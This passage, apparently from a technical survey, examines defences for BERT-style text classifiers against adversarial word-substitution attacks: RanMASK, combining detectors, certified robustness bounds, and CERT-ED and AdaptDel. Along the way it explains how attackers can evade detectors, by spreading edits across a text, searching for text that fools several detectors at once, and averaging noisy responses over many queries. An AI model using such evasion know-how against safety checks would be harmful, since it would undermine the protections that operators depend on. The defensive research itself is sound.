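High accuracy under attack may mean only that the attack program received too little information. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with RanMASK, a defence that classifies many randomly masked copies of a text and combines the results. Combining them by vote gives the attack less information than averaging their logits. With 5% of the words masked, a BERT classifier under attack by TextFooler got 68.6% of AG News texts right with voting, but 13.2% with averaging.

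A single edit rarely changes the outcome of a vote, so a greedy attack on a voting defence can't tell which edits bring it closer to success. Averaged logits would reveal this gradual progress. Zeng and colleagues expect voting defences to do much worse against attacks that change several words at a time, and they recommend averaging logits to measure real robustness. RS&V adds up logits, so it lacks this protection, but its random choice of words still makes its responses noisy. An attacker could reduce the noise by averaging over many queries.

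### Combining detectors

Different detectors miss different attacks. Suppose an attacker makes 43 equal edits to the film review and stops at a margin of 0.17, just enough to keep the wrong classification if any one edit is masked. Even if RTD-Guard masked five edited words, the probability of the wrong class would fall only from 54% to 34%, and that 20-point drop is below its threshold. But WDR would flag the text because its scores would all be close to zero, and a simple confidence check would flag it too. Raising the margin to avoid these two detectors would take more edits or edits with larger effects.

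Each additional detector also adds false alarms. If three detectors each flag 10% of ordinary texts and their mistakes are independent, 27% of ordinary texts will trigger at least one alarm. To bring the total back to 10%, the operator would have to set each detector to flag only about 3.5% of ordinary texts, and each would then miss more attacks.

Experiments with images suggest that combining detectors can bring only a small benefit. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three detectors and treated an image as adversarial if any of them flagged it. The combination was not much more secure than the individual detectors, because images made to fool one often fooled the others too. Detectors that measure nearly the same thing, such as WDR and GradMask, are probably the least useful to combine. ELECTRA's predictions from context do not depend on the victim classifier, so adding ELECTRA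 to either of them may help more, but an attacker could still search for text that evades both detectors at once.

A detector can also combine classifiers. *SEPP* (2021) compares the probabilities that several classifiers assign to the same text and uses disagreement to identify attacks. It detected 96.3% of texts with which PWWS had fooled one of the classifiers. The classifiers would be less likely to disagree if the attacker searched for edits that fooled all of them.

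### Guarantees from random masking

Random masking can also guarantee that a classifier's answer won't change under any attack that alters up to a certain number of words, however the attacker finds the words or divides the effect among them. Researchers call this certified robustness. It doesn't require a detector to recognize the attack.

In RanMASK, the guarantee follows from a comparison of masked copies. Suppose that a text $x$ has $h$ words, that the attacker changes $d$ of them to produce $x'$, and that each copy keeps $k$ random words and masks the rest. If a copy happens to mask all the changed words, it is the same for $x$ and $x'$ and gets the same label. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can differ. Their share is

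$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

Let $p_c(x)$ be the share of copies of $x$ that the classifier assigns to the correct class $c$. Zeng and colleagues prove that

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \leq \beta\Delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of correct labels among those copies of $x$ that keep a word in one of the changed positions. The prediction is safe if $p_c(x) - \beta\Delta > 0.5$, because the correct class then still has a majority after the attack.

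For example, if 90% of the words in a 40-word text are masked, each copy keeps four. If the attacker changes four words, $\Delta$ is 36%. In the worst case, $\beta$ is 1, and the text is safe if more than 86% of its copies get the right label. No text of this length can be safe against seven changes at this masking rate, even if the classifier labels every copy correctly.

Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ to about $p_c(x)$, which lowers the required share in this example to 78%. They justify this by averaging over randomly chosen positions. The worst-case value of $\beta$ is safer, because an attacker does not choose positions at random and copies that keep the most informative words are more likely to be correct.

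#### The published numbers

Zeng and colleagues report that at least half of all texts are safe against any change of five words on AG News and two words on SST-2. Both numbers appear to be one too high, so the correct medians are probably four and one. With 40% of the words masked, a changed word stays visible in 60% of the copies, so their condition for safety can't hold for even one changed word, yet their table gives a median of one. The published procedure increases the number of words until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the one before it.

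The guarantee also lowers accuracy. On unaltered AG News texts, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST-2, masking 70% of the words reduced accuracy to 83.3%, and training failed at 90% because most copies no longer contained a word that revealed the sentiment.

RanMASK's guarantee covers replacements but not insertions, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who adds even one word, as BAE can. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes random words instead of masking them, so its guarantee covers any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions. In the table below, SpamAssassin is a collection of emails, and LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news.

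| Dataset | Average length in words | Words deleted | Median number of edits covered | Accuracy without and with CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 2 | 94.8% → 93.3% |
| IMDb | 231 | 90% | 2 | 93.5% → 88.3% |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 6 | 98.0% → 97.8% |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 6 | 99.2% → 98.3% |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 8 | 94.2% → 92.1% |

Huang and colleagues also ran RanMASK on AG News and got a median of two words at an accuracy of 93.9%. Zeng and colleagues' table gives the figure as three words at the same accuracy, which fits the suspected error.

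The deletion rate limits how many edits CERT-ED can cover, regardless of the length of the text. If the detector deletes each word with 90% probability, six changed words all disappear from 53% of the copies, but seven all disappear from only 48%, which is less than half. Six is the maximum at that rate, and the median text in SpamAssassin and LUN already reaches it.

Longer texts can usually tolerate more deletions, so the same team made the deletion rate depend on length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median number of altered texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude as a result. That corresponds to only about four or five more edits. In CERT-ED's results, each additional edit adds six or seven orders of magnitude, because the attacker can make it almost anywhere in the text and with almost any word.

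Researchers have since used similar methods to protect models that rank documents for search (*RobustMask*, 2025) and large language models (*CluCERT*, 2025). *CluCERT* replaces masked words with similar ones. *RobustMask* explicitly relies on the attacker changing relatively few words, so that random masks are likely to hide at least one of them.

An attacker who may spread changes over 20% of the words in an average IMDb review can make 43 edits, while CERT-ED's median guarantee on that dataset covers two. By Tramèr's proof, a detector that stopped every attack of up to 43 replacements would imply that some classifier can withstand any 21 replacements, so detectors will not easily close this gap.
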